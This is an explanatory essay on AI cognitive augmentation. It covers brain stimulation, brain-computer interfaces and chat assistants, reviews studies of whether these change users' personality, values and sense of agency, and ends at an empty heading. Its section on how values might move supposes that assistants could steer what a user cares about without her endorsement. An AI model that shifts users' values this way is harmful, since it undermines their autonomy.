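# Preserving human agency and values under AI cognitive augmentation

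## What is AI cognitive augmentation, and how could it change what a person values?

AI cognitive augmentation is the lasting use of an AI system, worn, implanted or on a screen, as part of how a person thinks, decides or communicates. It includes a student drafting every essay with a chatbot and a man with paralysis typing through electrodes in his brain, but not someone asking a chatbot for a recipe once a month. People adopt these systems to do things they already want to do, but using them to think may also affect what they care about. The question here is whether that can happen without their agreement.

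Augmentation differs from ordinary tool use mostly in how much the user relies on it. In *Consent in flux*, an analysis of the ethics of brain implants, Zhao and Lin (2026) describe how a long-term user may stop saying "I move the robotic arm" and start saying "I moved my arm". The device has become a steady means of acting for such a user, and losing it is unlike putting down a tool. Zhao and Lin do not estimate how many users reach that point. They also consider implants special partly because they link directly to the brain, so their argument applies only partly to phones.

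### Values and the words around them

A value is a relatively stable standard by which a person judges what matters. Suppose a nurse, Nora, turns down well-paid Sunday shifts to have lunch with her father, because one of her values is that family comes before money. A preference is narrower, a leaning towards one option over another on some occasion. If it is raining this Sunday, Nora may prefer to stay in bed, and she can even act on that preference without her value changing.

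A belief concerns how things are. Nora believes that her father is lonely. If she learned that he had joined a choir and was out most weekends, she might visit less without caring about him any less. This makes values hard to study, because a change in belief can produce the same behaviour as a change in values. Someone who only counts Nora's visits cannot tell which has changed.

Agency is the capacity to form intentions for one's own reasons and act on them. Nora exercises it when she decides to visit her father because she wants to see him, and then drives over. The sense of agency is the feeling of being the one who causes an action, and it does not always match actual control. If Nora's phone sent her father a warm message before she had decided anything, she might well remember the message later as her own doing.

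Endorsement means that a person accepts, on reflection, a value or the way she came to hold it. She can accept one without the other. For example, Nora might be content, on reflection, to care more about her career, but still object when she learns that an app had pushed her in that direction for months.

Value drift is a gradual change in a person's values. If over three years Nora comes to care more about promotion and less about Sundays, her values have drifted, whatever the cause. The term covers both good and bad changes. Marriage, illness, books and new colleagues all change people's values, and people often approve of the result in hindsight. The specific worry about AI is that a system could cause drift that the person does not endorse, or would not endorse if she knew how it came about.

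### Four kinds of system

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons place electrodes in a chosen region of the brain, and a pulse generator sends current through them at settings chosen by a clinician. Standard DBS does not respond to brain activity and needs no AI. Neurologists use it for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, dystonia and essential tremor. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay from MIT, notes that constant stimulation at preset levels relieves symptoms but can also cause involuntary movements, changes of mood and effects on thinking. These side effects make DBS relevant here even without AI, because they occur in patients whose brains a device has acted on directly, for years, under medical supervision.

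A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into commands, text or advice, and many BCIs only read brain activity. The electrodes may sit inside the cortex, on its surface or on the scalp. Zhao and Lin distinguish three types of BCI. Active BCIs require the user to perform a mental task such as imagining a movement, reactive BCIs depend on the user's attention to an outside stimulus, and passive BCIs measure ongoing activity without any effort by the user. The best-known implants for paralysis are active. Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts* describes a typical set-up, in which a chip in the motor cortex, which directs movement, records signals from single neurons or small groups of them, and machine-learning algorithms translate those signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm.

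Decoding speech takes more steps. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a system by Willett and colleagues in which electrodes record on 192 channels, software counts neural firing in 50-millisecond slices, a neural network converts the counts into probabilities for each speech sound, and a language model assembles the sounds into sentences. The system produces 62 words a minute and gets roughly one word in four wrong. The essay likens this to mending a broken wire between intention and action, since the motor cortex carries what the patient is trying to say and not private thought. The comparison fits the electrodes, but it fits the language model less well, because the model chooses a likely sentence and so influences the wording. Tang and colleagues used scans of areas outside the motor cortex to reconstruct the gist of language that people were hearing or imagining, though participants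 could defeat the decoder by thinking about something else.

A closed-loop device records brain activity and adjusts its electrical stimulation in response, without a decision by the user each time. In adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease, the implant tracks a brain rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement, and changes the stimulation as the rhythm gets stronger or weaker. Some controllers learn the best response for each patient and keep learning. An ordinary generator keeps its settings until a clinician changes them, but *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that a controller that updates itself could gradually move away from the behaviour its makers tested, and that neither patient nor doctor could inspect the reasons.

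AI assistants need no implant. They take in words, images, documents and often a record of earlier conversations, and produce answers, drafts, recommendations and finished tasks. An assistant runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on a vast amount of text and then train further to give replies that people rate as helpful. It has no access to the user's brain beyond what the user types or says, but a paragraph it writes can give Nora a reason to skip lunch, which current from an electrode cannot do. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* of September 2026, the European Group on Ethics, a panel that advises the European Commission, compared the potential of AI-driven neurotechnology to that of language models, which already draw on and shape their users' thoughts, emotions and preferences.

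A person can use a brain implant and an AI assistant together. Bradford Smith has ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement) and cannot speak. He types with an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, and according to Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* he has used the chatbot Grok to draft his replies on social media. The drafts let him reply faster, but they also make it harder to tell what Smith means from what Grok suggests. His implant only reads brain signals, so Grok's drafts would raise the same doubt if he typed on a keyboard, although he has more reason to accept them because writing each word is slow for him.

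### Where the technology stands in late 2026

On 13 March 2026, China's medical regulator approved NEO, the first invasive brain-computer interface (BCI) that any country has cleared for sale. Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* describes the device, made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, as a coin-sized wireless implant that rests on the brain's outer membrane and controls a robotic glove. According to *World's First BCI Device Registration Approved* (Gong, 2026), the approval covers only patients aged 18 to 60 who have quadriplegia from a neck injury and cannot grasp, but still have some use of the upper arm.

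On 13 July, surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai carried out the first implantation after approval, according to Fudan University's *World’s First* (2026). The patient, who had injured his neck in a car accident ten years earlier, can now pick up objects and pour water with the glove. By 5 December, there had been 14 commercial implantations, and about 120 people in China had lived with some kind of BCI implant for more than a month, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*. The article also puts the number of Chinese users of non-invasive BCIs at several hundred thousand or more.

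The United States has not approved any BCI implant for sale. In November 2026 Neuralink announced that the Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a trial called LINK. The company calls LINK the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI, meaning a late-stage trial whose results could support an application to sell the device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies, that people with ALS may be eligible for the new one, and that the implant remains investigational.

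All of these implants serve patients. Using implants to enhance healthy people is still a proposal. Neuralink's original ambitions in 2016 included meshing human brains with AI, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Has Implanted Its First Chip in a Human Brain*, and some people defend the idea as a way for humanity to keep pace with machines. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) discusses enhancement as a prospect and raises questions about autonomy and selfhood. The practical obstacles include the risk of infection from brain surgery and implants that shift or cause scar tissue that weakens their signals. A patient whose present aid produces 10 to 15 words a minute gains a great deal from a device that produces 62. A healthy person already talks at more than twice that speed and would take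 the surgical risk without communicating any faster.

Assistants are the most common form of AI cognitive augmentation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up 350 million in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The two figures overlap, since many people use both products, and neither shows how many users rely on an assistant steadily enough to count as augmented. Even so, OpenAI alone has about eight million weekly users for each of the 120 Chinese patients and 30 or so Neuralink participants.

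### How values might move

Five routes seem possible, and Nora can illustrate each.

- A device may change mood or motivation directly. Stimulation that left Nora more driven and less easily touched by her father's loneliness could send her to work on Sundays without anyone having given her a reason.
- A system may change which options a person notices. An assistant that plans Nora's week around open shifts and unpaid bills may never list the lunch, and what she no longer considers she may in time no longer care about.
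- People may adopt as their own what they have written with help. Nora asks for a polite excuse, the draft explains that her career needs her attention just now, and after sending a few such messages she comes to think so.
- People may defer to advice. Nora asks whether to take a promotion that would end her free Sundays, gets a confident and well-argued yes, and lets it settle what matters to her as if that were a question of fact.
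- A system and its user may adapt to each other. Nora answers suggestions about work more readily than suggestions about family, the assistant's later suggestions lean towards work, and her next answers lean further.

Only a device that stimulates the brain can use the direct route. Any on-screen assistant can use the other four routes, but none of them is unique to AI. A mentor's advice or a ghostwriter's phrasing can influence a person in the same way. But an assistant can combine several of these routes in one private conversation, day after day.

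People who write about implants also worry about mutual adaptation. The European Group on Ethics holds that systems joining AI to neurotechnology could infer hidden mental states, tailor their influence to the person and shape thinking through continuous feedback, though it grants that these abilities are unevenly developed. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* goes further, arguing that because adaptive deep brain stimulation for depression already acts on mood circuits in real time, there is no practical obstacle between steadying a patient's mood and nudging the patient's choices. That conclusion is premature, because the essay names no device that has steered anyone's decisions. An implant that follows a rhythm linked to tremor also has no information about what its user cares about, unlike an assistant with a year of Nora's messages.

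### Why patients are an imperfect guide

Implant patients still offer evidence about people without implants. The device starts working on a known date, so doctors and relatives can compare the patient before and after. With DBS, a clinician can also lower the current or switch it off and see whether a change in the patient goes away. Nobody can isolate the effects of regularly asking a chatbot for advice as clearly.

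But the patients are ill, and Parkinson's disease, its drugs and recovery can each alter mood and motivation on their own. A woman who can suddenly move again may leave an old routine because she has new choices, even though her values haven't changed. A change in a patient may therefore have causes that don't apply to healthy users of an assistant.

These implants were also built to ease symptoms such as tremor, not to persuade, so any effect on what the patient cares about is a side effect. An AI assistant produces language for a reader, and its developers have commercial reasons to want that reader to come back. Reassuring results from implants would therefore be weak evidence about the effects of deferring to an assistant or writing with its help. Alarming results might not transfer either, because implants deliver electrical current to the brain and assistants do not.

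Patients are also closely observed, through follow-up visits and by families who know what to look for, whereas no clinician checks on someone who has talked to an assistant every evening for two years. But even with close observation, a small trial can miss changes in values. If none of 30 participants showed a change, the true rate could still be as high as about one in ten. Far rarer effects would matter among assistant users, because a change in one of every ten thousand of OpenAI's weekly users would affect 120,000 people.

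## Does brain stimulation change a person's personality or values?

Most people who receive deep brain stimulation (DBS) keep their personality, as far as anyone has measured it. Some do change, a few in ways that alarm their families, and in some cases the stimulation clearly caused the change. It is much harder to say whether patients' values change, because hardly anyone has measured them.

### Early reports of estrangement

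In 2006 a Paris team that included Michael Schüpbach and Yves Agid described 29 people with Parkinson's disease before and after deep brain stimulation (DBS). After surgery, patients moved better and reported a better quality of life, but 17 of 24 couples ran into marital conflict, and some patients said they felt like a robot or an electric doll. Over the next decade many philosophers and ethicists drew on such remarks to write about DBS as a threat to the self.

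The philosopher Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed 17 patients for *I Miss Being Me* (2017). One said of a day on the wrong setting, "I wasn't me, and I knew I wasn't me". Another described bouts of uncontrollable emotion and feeling that they had left their true self far behind.

In *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* (2019), Kubu, Ford and colleagues interpret the same interviews from a clinical perspective. They regard the first patient's episode as a side effect, not a change of personality, because the patient knew that the current had been raised that day and could be lowered again. They suggest that the second patient may have had a panic attack, or the heightened tearfulness that Parkinson's disease itself can cause. Much depends on the definition of "personality", a word psychologists reserve for lasting patterns.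 But an unreported side effect can also last, and a person who is "not herself" for a month may make decisions in that time that she has to live with afterwards.

### The 2018 review and the replies

In 2018 Gilbert and two colleagues challenged the literature to which he had contributed. They went through more than 1,500 articles and found that theoretical papers about DBS and the self were multiplying while first-hand studies remained few. Theorists often relied on single case reports. Kubu and colleagues report that 21 of 64 papers found a change in personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy or self, and that Gilbert's team thought only eight of those 21 offered significant evidence. The team saw the biggest gap as the lack of research that could show DBS to be the cause. They called the discussion a bubble and worried that patients might refuse a useful operation out of fear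 of an effect that no one had established.

*Neuroethics* published a special issue of responses to the review. Bluhm and Cabrera objected that its narrow search terms had excluded many interview studies, and that randomised trials are bad at catching rare side effects. Snoek, de Haan and colleagues objected that it lumped six different concepts together without defining them, and warned that ranking quantitative data above interviews would keep patients from being heard. Pugh and colleagues doubted that a randomised trial could settle whether stimulation causes such changes. They preferred to compare the same patient under different conditions, and thought it more important to ask how much the changes matter morally.

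Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen (2020), in *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*, answered that they had never claimed their work was a systematic review. They agreed that researchers need interviews to learn what a change is like for the patient, but held that interviews cannot establish its cause. On the robot and the electric doll, they noted that Schüpbach's team had suggested these patients had difficulty accepting the implant, but had not discussed whether they were less able to act for themselves. They also saw a problem with comparing patients on and off stimulation, because years of current may change the connections between nerve cells, and those changes may persist after the device is turned off. They recommended an agnostic view for the time being.

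Gilbert and colleagues set too strict a standard by requiring a cause to be either necessary or sufficient for its effect, and treating deep brain stimulation (DBS) as a mere accompaniment if it is neither. By that standard, smoking would not cause lung cancer, since many smokers never get it and some non-smokers do. DBS could similarly make a change more likely in some patients without guaranteeing it in any. But the review had a point about the evidence, because nobody at the time knew how often these changes happened.

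### Studies that began before surgery

People are poor judges of what they were like several years ago, especially if they have been seriously ill since. Better studies therefore assess patients before and after the operation.

*Becoming more oneself?* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017) summarises a study by Pham and colleagues of 40 Parkinson's patients, who were more impulsive, more self-centred and less persistent three months after surgery. Relatives described them as less thoughtful and more likely to act on the spur of the moment, but the patients had not noticed. Pham's team suspected that patients had become less aware of their own behaviour. Relatives can misjudge too. A wife who has spent years helping her husband get dressed may find him reckless when he starts driving himself around, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which of them is right.

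The most informative study so far is *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), from the Cleveland Clinic. Before surgery, Parkinson's patients named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. The patient and a care partner, usually a spouse, each rated how strongly the patient showed those characteristics before the operation and again six and twelve months later. The researchers approached every suitable candidate in turn and 52 of 54 agreed, so the sample did not consist of people who volunteered because they had unusual experiences to report. Forty-nine pairs completed all three rounds of ratings.

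Average ratings from both patients and partners rose. For individual patients, Merner and colleagues counted a change as meaningful if a rating moved by at least one standard deviation between the first round and the six-month round. Patients gave 147 ratings in each round, three apiece. Of these, 38 rose meaningfully and 5 fell meaningfully, with the falls occurring in four patients. Partners recorded 42 meaningful changes, also including 5 falls in four patients.

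These numbers are reassuring, but the study had no control group, so we don't know how similar patients would have rated themselves after another year on drugs alone. One would not expect a rise, though, because Parkinson's disease gets worse with time. Patients who have had brain surgery also want it to have been worthwhile, which may have influenced their ratings. Merner and colleagues think this had little effect because they waited at least six months, but such hopes may well last that long. Their threshold of one standard deviation is a statistical convention, and some of the 43 changes may be measurement noise. With only 49 patients, the study could also easily have missed rare changes.

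One care partner reported a meaningful loss in the category that covers kindness, generosity and affection, but no patient did. This fits with what Pham's team found. A single rating is not proof, but a patient may be the last to notice this kind of change.

### Obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression

Psychiatric patients want treatment to change how they think and feel, which makes an unwanted change harder to identify. De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. Thirteen said they had become more themselves, four said they had not changed, and one felt less herself. Several of the thirteen disliked particular effects. One patient's sex drive increased so sharply that she felt as if someone else were standing next to her, until her therapist found a better stimulation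 setting.

The proportions are a poor guide to patients in general, since the researchers chose people with a wide range of experiences. Patients at this hospital also receive cognitive behavioural therapy with brain stimulation. Many had fallen ill so young that they had no healthy adult self to compare themselves with. They usually thought back to childhood or asked a sibling.

In *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2023) interviewed six patients and five caregivers before surgery, and all but one of the patients again afterwards. The trial was unusually careful. During the first five months of stimulation, patients went through five settings, including one with no current, without knowing which was which. But the second interviews took place nine to eleven months after stimulation began,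 when the blinded phase was over and patients knew the device was on. The blinding therefore does not strengthen what they said about their personalities.

Two patients had a lasting benefit, and both felt that an earlier self had returned. One man had wondered before the operation whether it might change his values. Afterwards he said he was the person he had been 20 years earlier. His caregiver broadly agreed but found him a little more self-centred, which she put down to his long illness.

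In two other trials, depressed patients completed a standard personality questionnaire, and Thomson and colleagues report that the results differed. Bewernick and colleagues found no personality change in 21 patients over five years, even though their depression improved. Ramasubbu and colleagues found that 22 patients became less neurotic and more extraverted as they recovered. The two teams stimulated different parts of the brain, which may explain the difference. But severely depressed people tend to score high on neuroticism and low on extraversion whatever their usual personality, so the changes Ramasubbu and colleagues found may largely reflect the depression lifting.

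### The man who took to Johnny Cash

One of the OCD patients is the best example of a preference that depends on stimulation. Mantione and colleagues published his case in 2014, and de Haan and colleagues also interviewed him, using the pseudonym Adrian. He had lived with OCD for at least 45 years and used to listen to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and some Dutch music. After the operation he lost, by his own estimate, 95% of his compulsions, and he developed a great liking for Johnny Cash. Mantione and colleagues reported that he lost this liking when the stimulation stopped and returned to his old favourites.

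Adrian's taste in music came and went with the battery, so the progress of his disease cannot explain it. It is less certain that the current acted on that taste directly. When clinicians tried other settings, his compulsions returned at once, and they may have left him in no mood for anything new. The case shows that the preference depended on stimulation, perhaps through its effect on his symptoms or mood.

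A taste in music is a preference, not a value, but Adrian's wife complains of deeper changes. According to de Haan and colleagues, she says he talks to strangers in shops, doesn't notice when he is annoying people, and tells friends at length about DBS research without asking much about their lives. She feels he is not the man she married. Adrian believes he has become the man he would have been without OCD, and their disagreement raises the question of whether such changes are authentic. The clinicians tried different settings, but none suited them both.

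### Experiments on healthy volunteers

Changes in personality or values are easier to attribute to stimulation in healthy volunteers, because they have no illness that could worsen or improve. Researchers stimulate their brains from outside the skull rather than through implanted electrodes, using magnetic pulses or weak currents that reach the surface of the brain.

In 2006 Daria Knoch, Ernst Fehr and colleagues used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often reject unfair offers even though this costs them money. After magnetic pulses dampened activity in the right prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, volunteers were much more willing to accept such offers, though they still judged them very unfair.

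In 2013, Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr applied a weak current to the same general area while volunteers decided how much money to share with another player. When the current made the area more excitable, the volunteers shared more if the other player could punish them and less if the player could not. Current that made the area less excitable had the opposite effects. Neither current changed the volunteers' beliefs about what was fair.

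Each experiment took place in a single session, and the after-effects of this kind of stimulation usually fade within about an hour, so the results don't show what months of stimulation would do. But in both experiments, people acted differently while their standard of fairness stayed the same, which is a good reason not to infer a change of values from behaviour alone.

### What else changes after surgery

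When a Parkinson's patient seems different a year after surgery to implant an electrode, the current is only one possible cause. The usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, where the part that serves movement lies next to parts that serve thinking and emotion. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* that stimulation can spread into these neighbouring circuits and affect mood, motivation and self-restraint. A change caused by the current should begin soon after a new setting and ease when the current is lowered. Clinicians who treat movement disorders told Thomson's team that most of the personality changes they see appear in the first few months and pass. Sometimes ending the change means losing movement, as it did for one Dutch patient who had to choose between mania and immobility.

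The electrode's position also matters. If it sits slightly too low, the stimulation needed to control tremor may also reach emotional circuits, and surgeons sometimes have to move it. Mosley and colleagues described ten Parkinson's patients with psychiatric symptoms after DBS, three of whom had no psychiatric history. The symptoms lessened after clinicians adjusted the stimulation or repositioned the electrode. That pattern is hard to explain unless the current played a large part. None of these patients thought they had become someone else, although some felt that the stimulation had overridden their will.

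Changes in medication also make the effects of DBS harder to isolate. Dopamine drugs can cause gambling, overspending and hypersexuality in some patients, and successful DBS allows doctors to cut the dose. The lower dose may end a gambling habit that the drugs had started, but it may also leave a patient apathetic, because the drugs had been sustaining motivation. Doctors have reported pathological gambling that improved after DBS and cases that began after it, so knowing that someone had the operation is not enough to explain what followed. Gilbert and colleagues cite a study by Lhommée's team in which personality changes probably resulted from the reduction in drugs.

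Parkinson's disease continues to progress after surgery because DBS does not stop the loss of nerve cells. As the disease spreads through the cortex, it can alter judgement and feeling by itself. Wilt and colleagues collected estimates that 30 to 40% of people with Parkinson's have depression or anxiety, and that between 17 and 70% have apathy. A patient who becomes withdrawn four years after surgery may well have become withdrawn without it.

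Recovery can also disrupt family life. Merner and colleagues quote Agid's explanation that the unhappy patients in Paris had trouble fitting back into family, social and working life, and that their personalities had not directly changed. In the depression study, one husband had made all the decisions for ten years and found it hard to stop once his wife was better. He described the marriage as more complicated than before. Hope and attention also have effects. In one trial of DBS for depression that de Haan and colleagues discuss, 3 of 15 patients responded with the current on, as did 2 of 14 whose device delivered no current.

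A randomised trial could separate the effect of surgery from most of this by operating on some patients at once and others a year later. Wilt and colleagues found only one randomised trial that had measured personality traits. In that trial, Boel and colleagues compared two electrode locations, so every patient had surgery.

### Traits and values

Psychologists often describe personality in layers, and Wilt and colleagues use three. The first is broad traits such as extraversion, the second is goals, values and attitudes, and the third is the story a person tells about their own life. They conclude that very little evidence shows any change in the first layer, traits, after deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Three studies measured both cooperativeness and self-directedness, and none found a change in either. Two studies found no difference in novelty seeking, one found signs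 of a decrease, and another found signs of an increase. Most of the samples were small, so these studies would have missed modest effects. An average can also stay flat while a few individuals change a great deal.

Researchers have paid much less attention to the second layer. Only one study in the review examined whether patients still wanted the same things after stimulation. Several studies examined whether patients could do more of what they wanted, and they generally could.

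In that study, Kubu and colleagues had patients rank two lists of goals before and after surgery. One list contained symptom goals, such as less tremor, and the other contained life goals, such as continuing to work or watching a grandson play football. Within three months, most patients had reordered their goals. The symptom rankings changed as symptoms improved, presumably because a problem that has gone away is no longer a priority. The life rankings changed only slightly, and those changes were unrelated to how much DBS had helped. Kubu and colleagues conclude that DBS did not change what their patients valued most.

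The data are encouraging but do not quite support that conclusion. The lack of a link between changes in patients' goals and how much they benefited does not rule out an effect of the stimulation, because current that reached an emotional circuit could alter someone's priorities whether or not it also improved his walking. The patients also chose their goals in connection with an operation, and few people mention values such as honesty or religion when asked what they hope to gain from surgery.

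Merner's study comes closer to values in one way, because the patients chose what to protect. But it recorded how much a patient still showed a characteristic, not how much she still cared about it. A generous woman might keep giving out of habit after she had stopped thinking that generosity mattered, and her ratings would not change. In the category closest to values, which included integrity, loyalty, tolerance and faith, seven patients reported a meaningful rise and one a fall.

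De Haan and colleagues concluded from their interviews that patients mostly acted differently while keeping the same values and outlook. Some said they had held the same opinions all along and now dared to voice them. The conclusion seems right for most of the group, but not for the woman they call Janet. She used to put keeping a friendship ahead of her own feelings. Since the operation she speaks her mind, has lost friends, and says that if she ends up with none, there is nothing she can do about it. She is also less interested in other people, which she dislikes about herself. One of Janet's values has probably changed, though she suspects she was like this before OCD made her so accommodating.

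More recent literature has not filled the gap. Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues (2025), in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, collected 77 publications from 2014 to 2024, only two of which were original articles with quantitative data. That count somewhat exaggerates the shortage, because they searched for discussions of ethics and would have missed many clinical studies. They mention a woman who had DBS for severe Tourette's syndrome. She was pleased with the result and felt more normal, but her family worried that her political and religious views had changed. Shaw and colleagues took the case from a commentary on the original report, and it is unclear from their account whether her convictions changed or whether, with her tics under control, she began expressing views she already held.

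## What happens to agency when an implant advises its user or acts on its own?

Unlike standard DBS, some implants respond to the brain activity they record. They may warn the patient, adjust their own stimulation, or move a cursor or a robotic arm. Most of the users interviewed felt in control of such devices, and several felt more in control of their lives, but at least one felt much less in control. People can also feel in control of a result that software has largely determined.

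### From brain signal to action

Electrodes record electrical activity, and software divides the recording into short stretches and measures features of each, such as the strength of a rhythm. A classifier, a program trained on the same person's earlier recordings, then estimates whether the latest stretch fits a pattern, such as the activity that tends to come before a seizure. If the estimate passes a threshold, the device responds.

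Whoever sets the threshold makes a decision on the user's behalf. In a seizure-warning device, a low threshold produces more false alarms, and a high one misses more seizures. A keen swimmer might prefer more false alarms, while someone who works at a desk might find them unbearable.

The effect on agency depends on the device. A warning device alerts the patient, who then decides whether to take medication, sit down or carry on. The user of a closed-loop stimulator decides whether to have the implant and can ask a clinician to reprogram it, but the device adjusts the stimulation without her input.

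With a BCI that moves a cursor, the user's decision comes first. Noland Arbaugh, who has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, received Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024. Vance explains in *The Merge* that the implant was meant to let Arbaugh move a cursor by thinking about where it should go, so he could plan a chess move and then play it. A decoder that moves a cursor has no part in choosing the chess move, so Vance overstates the case when writing of AI "fused right into his brain".

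### The seizure-warning trial

The most detailed accounts of living with an implant that advises its user come from an Australian trial for people with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Surgeons placed electrodes on the surface of the brain in 15 patients and ran leads through the neck to a unit below the collarbone. Software learned each patient's patterns, and a hand-held device showed when a seizure was likely. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the 15 patients, five in person for about an hour each and one by email.

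Four of the six patients said that the device had given them more confidence or control. Patient 1 felt able to do what he or she wanted, such as playing cricket. Patient 6 could bake and shower safely, slept better and thought she made better decisions. The device seemed alien to her at first, but she later compared it to a teddy bear and eventually said "it became me". Patient 4 ignored the signals and carried on as before.

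Patient 3 became depressed and recognised the feeling, because she had been depressed before. Her seizures had started when she was sixteen, but she had never really seen herself as an epileptic. Now she carried a device that was "always beeping and always red". She felt sick all the time, different from everyone else, and unable to control what she was going to do.

The device never acted for Patient 3 and left every decision to her, but she still felt that she had lost control. Keeping the user in charge of each decision therefore does not guarantee that she will feel in charge. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that doctors may be justified in refusing such implants to patients who already struggle with how they see their illness, but one patient's experience is weak evidence for that. A quieter display that Patient 3 could consult when she wanted might have spared her much of the distress.

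They also treat Patient 6's remark that "nothing could stop me" as a sign that she had a distorted view of her abilities. Perhaps she did, but someone who knows when a seizure is coming really can bathe more safely. To judge whether her confidence was misplaced, we would need to know how often the forecasts were right and what risks she took, and an interview cannot establish either.

### Patient R

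Rita Leggett, whom researchers call Patient R, took part in the same trial. She was Patient 14 of the 15 and had the operation at 49, according to downes.ca's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*. Before the operation, she could not go to the supermarket by herself and barely left the house, Gilbert recalls in the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*.

*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews with her over six years. With the implant, she felt more capable and more steadily herself, and she came to regard the device as part of her. She may well be Patient 6 from the earlier interviews, who made very similar remarks. If so, the two papers describe a single case of a person merging with her implant.

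NeuroVista, the Seattle company that made the device, ran out of money, and the participants had to give up their implants. Leggett tried to buy hers and was the last to have it removed. Trial agreements do not usually provide for maintaining an implant after the trial, as a post on a BMJ blog explains, so participants may have to accept its surgical removal even if they object. Gilbert and colleagues report that the removal caused Leggett lasting trauma, and they argue that it deprived her of abilities she had gained from the device and may have infringed her rights.

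One simple explanation for her grief is that she could no longer tell when a seizure was coming and lost the freedom the warnings had given her. She may also have lost something she experienced as part of herself. If she had received an external device that forecast seizures equally well, her reaction to it would have helped to separate these explanations. Either way, Leggett approved of the person she was with the implant, and other people took it away against her wishes. Removing a device can change someone without her endorsement, just as implanting one can.

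### Who takes the blame for a wrong command

A BCI that carries out commands can misread its user, and some users then blame themselves. In *What is it like to use a BCI?*, Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020) interviewed nine people with physical impairments who had tried BCIs in research studies. Eight had managed to operate one, two through electrodes implanted in the motor cortex and six with an electrode cap. All eight felt they were the ones acting. The output usually matched what they intended, and they thought of the BCI as a tool that could do nothing without them.

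Walter, who used a BCI for email and painting, estimated that about 95% of his commands came out right. He felt that he was also the one acting in the other 5%, and he was cross with himself for not concentrating when a wrong command appeared. Wolfgang reasoned that the computer did not make mistakes on purpose, so "it is on me". Both men had used a BCI in only three sessions. Karl, who had done about 20, felt less responsible for errors in the system. Wolfgang did not always blame himself, either. He attributed one bad day to noise from a building site and wondered another time whether the measurements had been poor.

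Users often cannot tell what caused an error, because a lapse in attention and a badly trained classifier can both produce the same wrong icon. Blaming themselves does little harm in a painting program, but it could do more with a speech decoder, if a user reads a sentence she did not intend and assumes she must have meant it.

Some DBS patients have the opposite worry about closed-loop stimulation. *Using brain-computer interfaces* (Kögel, Schmid and colleagues, 2019), a review of 73 publications, describes a study in which Klein and colleagues asked 15 people with standard implants about a future device that would respond to their brain activity. Some expected to express themselves better, while others feared that it would distort their sense of self. Participants also raised the concern that other people would hold the device responsible for what its user said or did. These patients were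 only imagining such a device, and the review found little in-depth research on how BCI users see themselves.

### Measuring the sense of agency

People cannot always say how much they feel in control, so psychologists also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When someone presses a key on purpose and a tone follows, she judges the gap between them to be shorter than when a magnetic pulse over her motor cortex moves her finger. A shorter estimate is therefore a sign that she feels she caused the tone.

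Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, applied this measure to people using a robotic hand. In the first experiment, 27 volunteers pressed a key with their own finger and then with the robotic hand, which they controlled by imagining a movement of their right hand. A classifier detected the imagined movement through an electrode cap. Each keypress produced a tone within a second, and the volunteers estimated the delay. Their average estimates were about the same for both hands, and the statistics favoured "no difference" by roughly five to one. Caspar and colleagues conclude that sensations from moving muscles are not essential to the sense of agency.

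Two opposite differences cancel out in the average. At the shortest delay, volunteers estimated 210 milliseconds with their own hand and 290 with the robotic one, as one would expect if the robotic hand weakened their sense of agency. At the longest delay the pattern reversed, and they estimated 624 milliseconds with their own hand and 541 with the robotic one. They may simply have judged time less precisely with the robotic hand, which they always used second and found more tiring.

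Volunteers also rated the extent to which the robotic hand had moved by their own will. These ratings were higher among volunteers whose signals the classifier had read more accurately in training, although nobody had told them their accuracy scores. In the second experiment, Caspar and colleagues found that people felt a weaker sense of agency when they had less control over the hand. People who controlled it better also felt more strongly that it belonged to them.

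So the sense of agency seems to depend on whether the result matches the intention, as Kögel's interviewees also described. But software can improve that match without the user contributing more, by guessing what she wants and finishing the task. Caspar and colleagues did not test this, but if their findings extend to such software, a person could feel more in control as the software did more of the work.

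### Software that finishes the action

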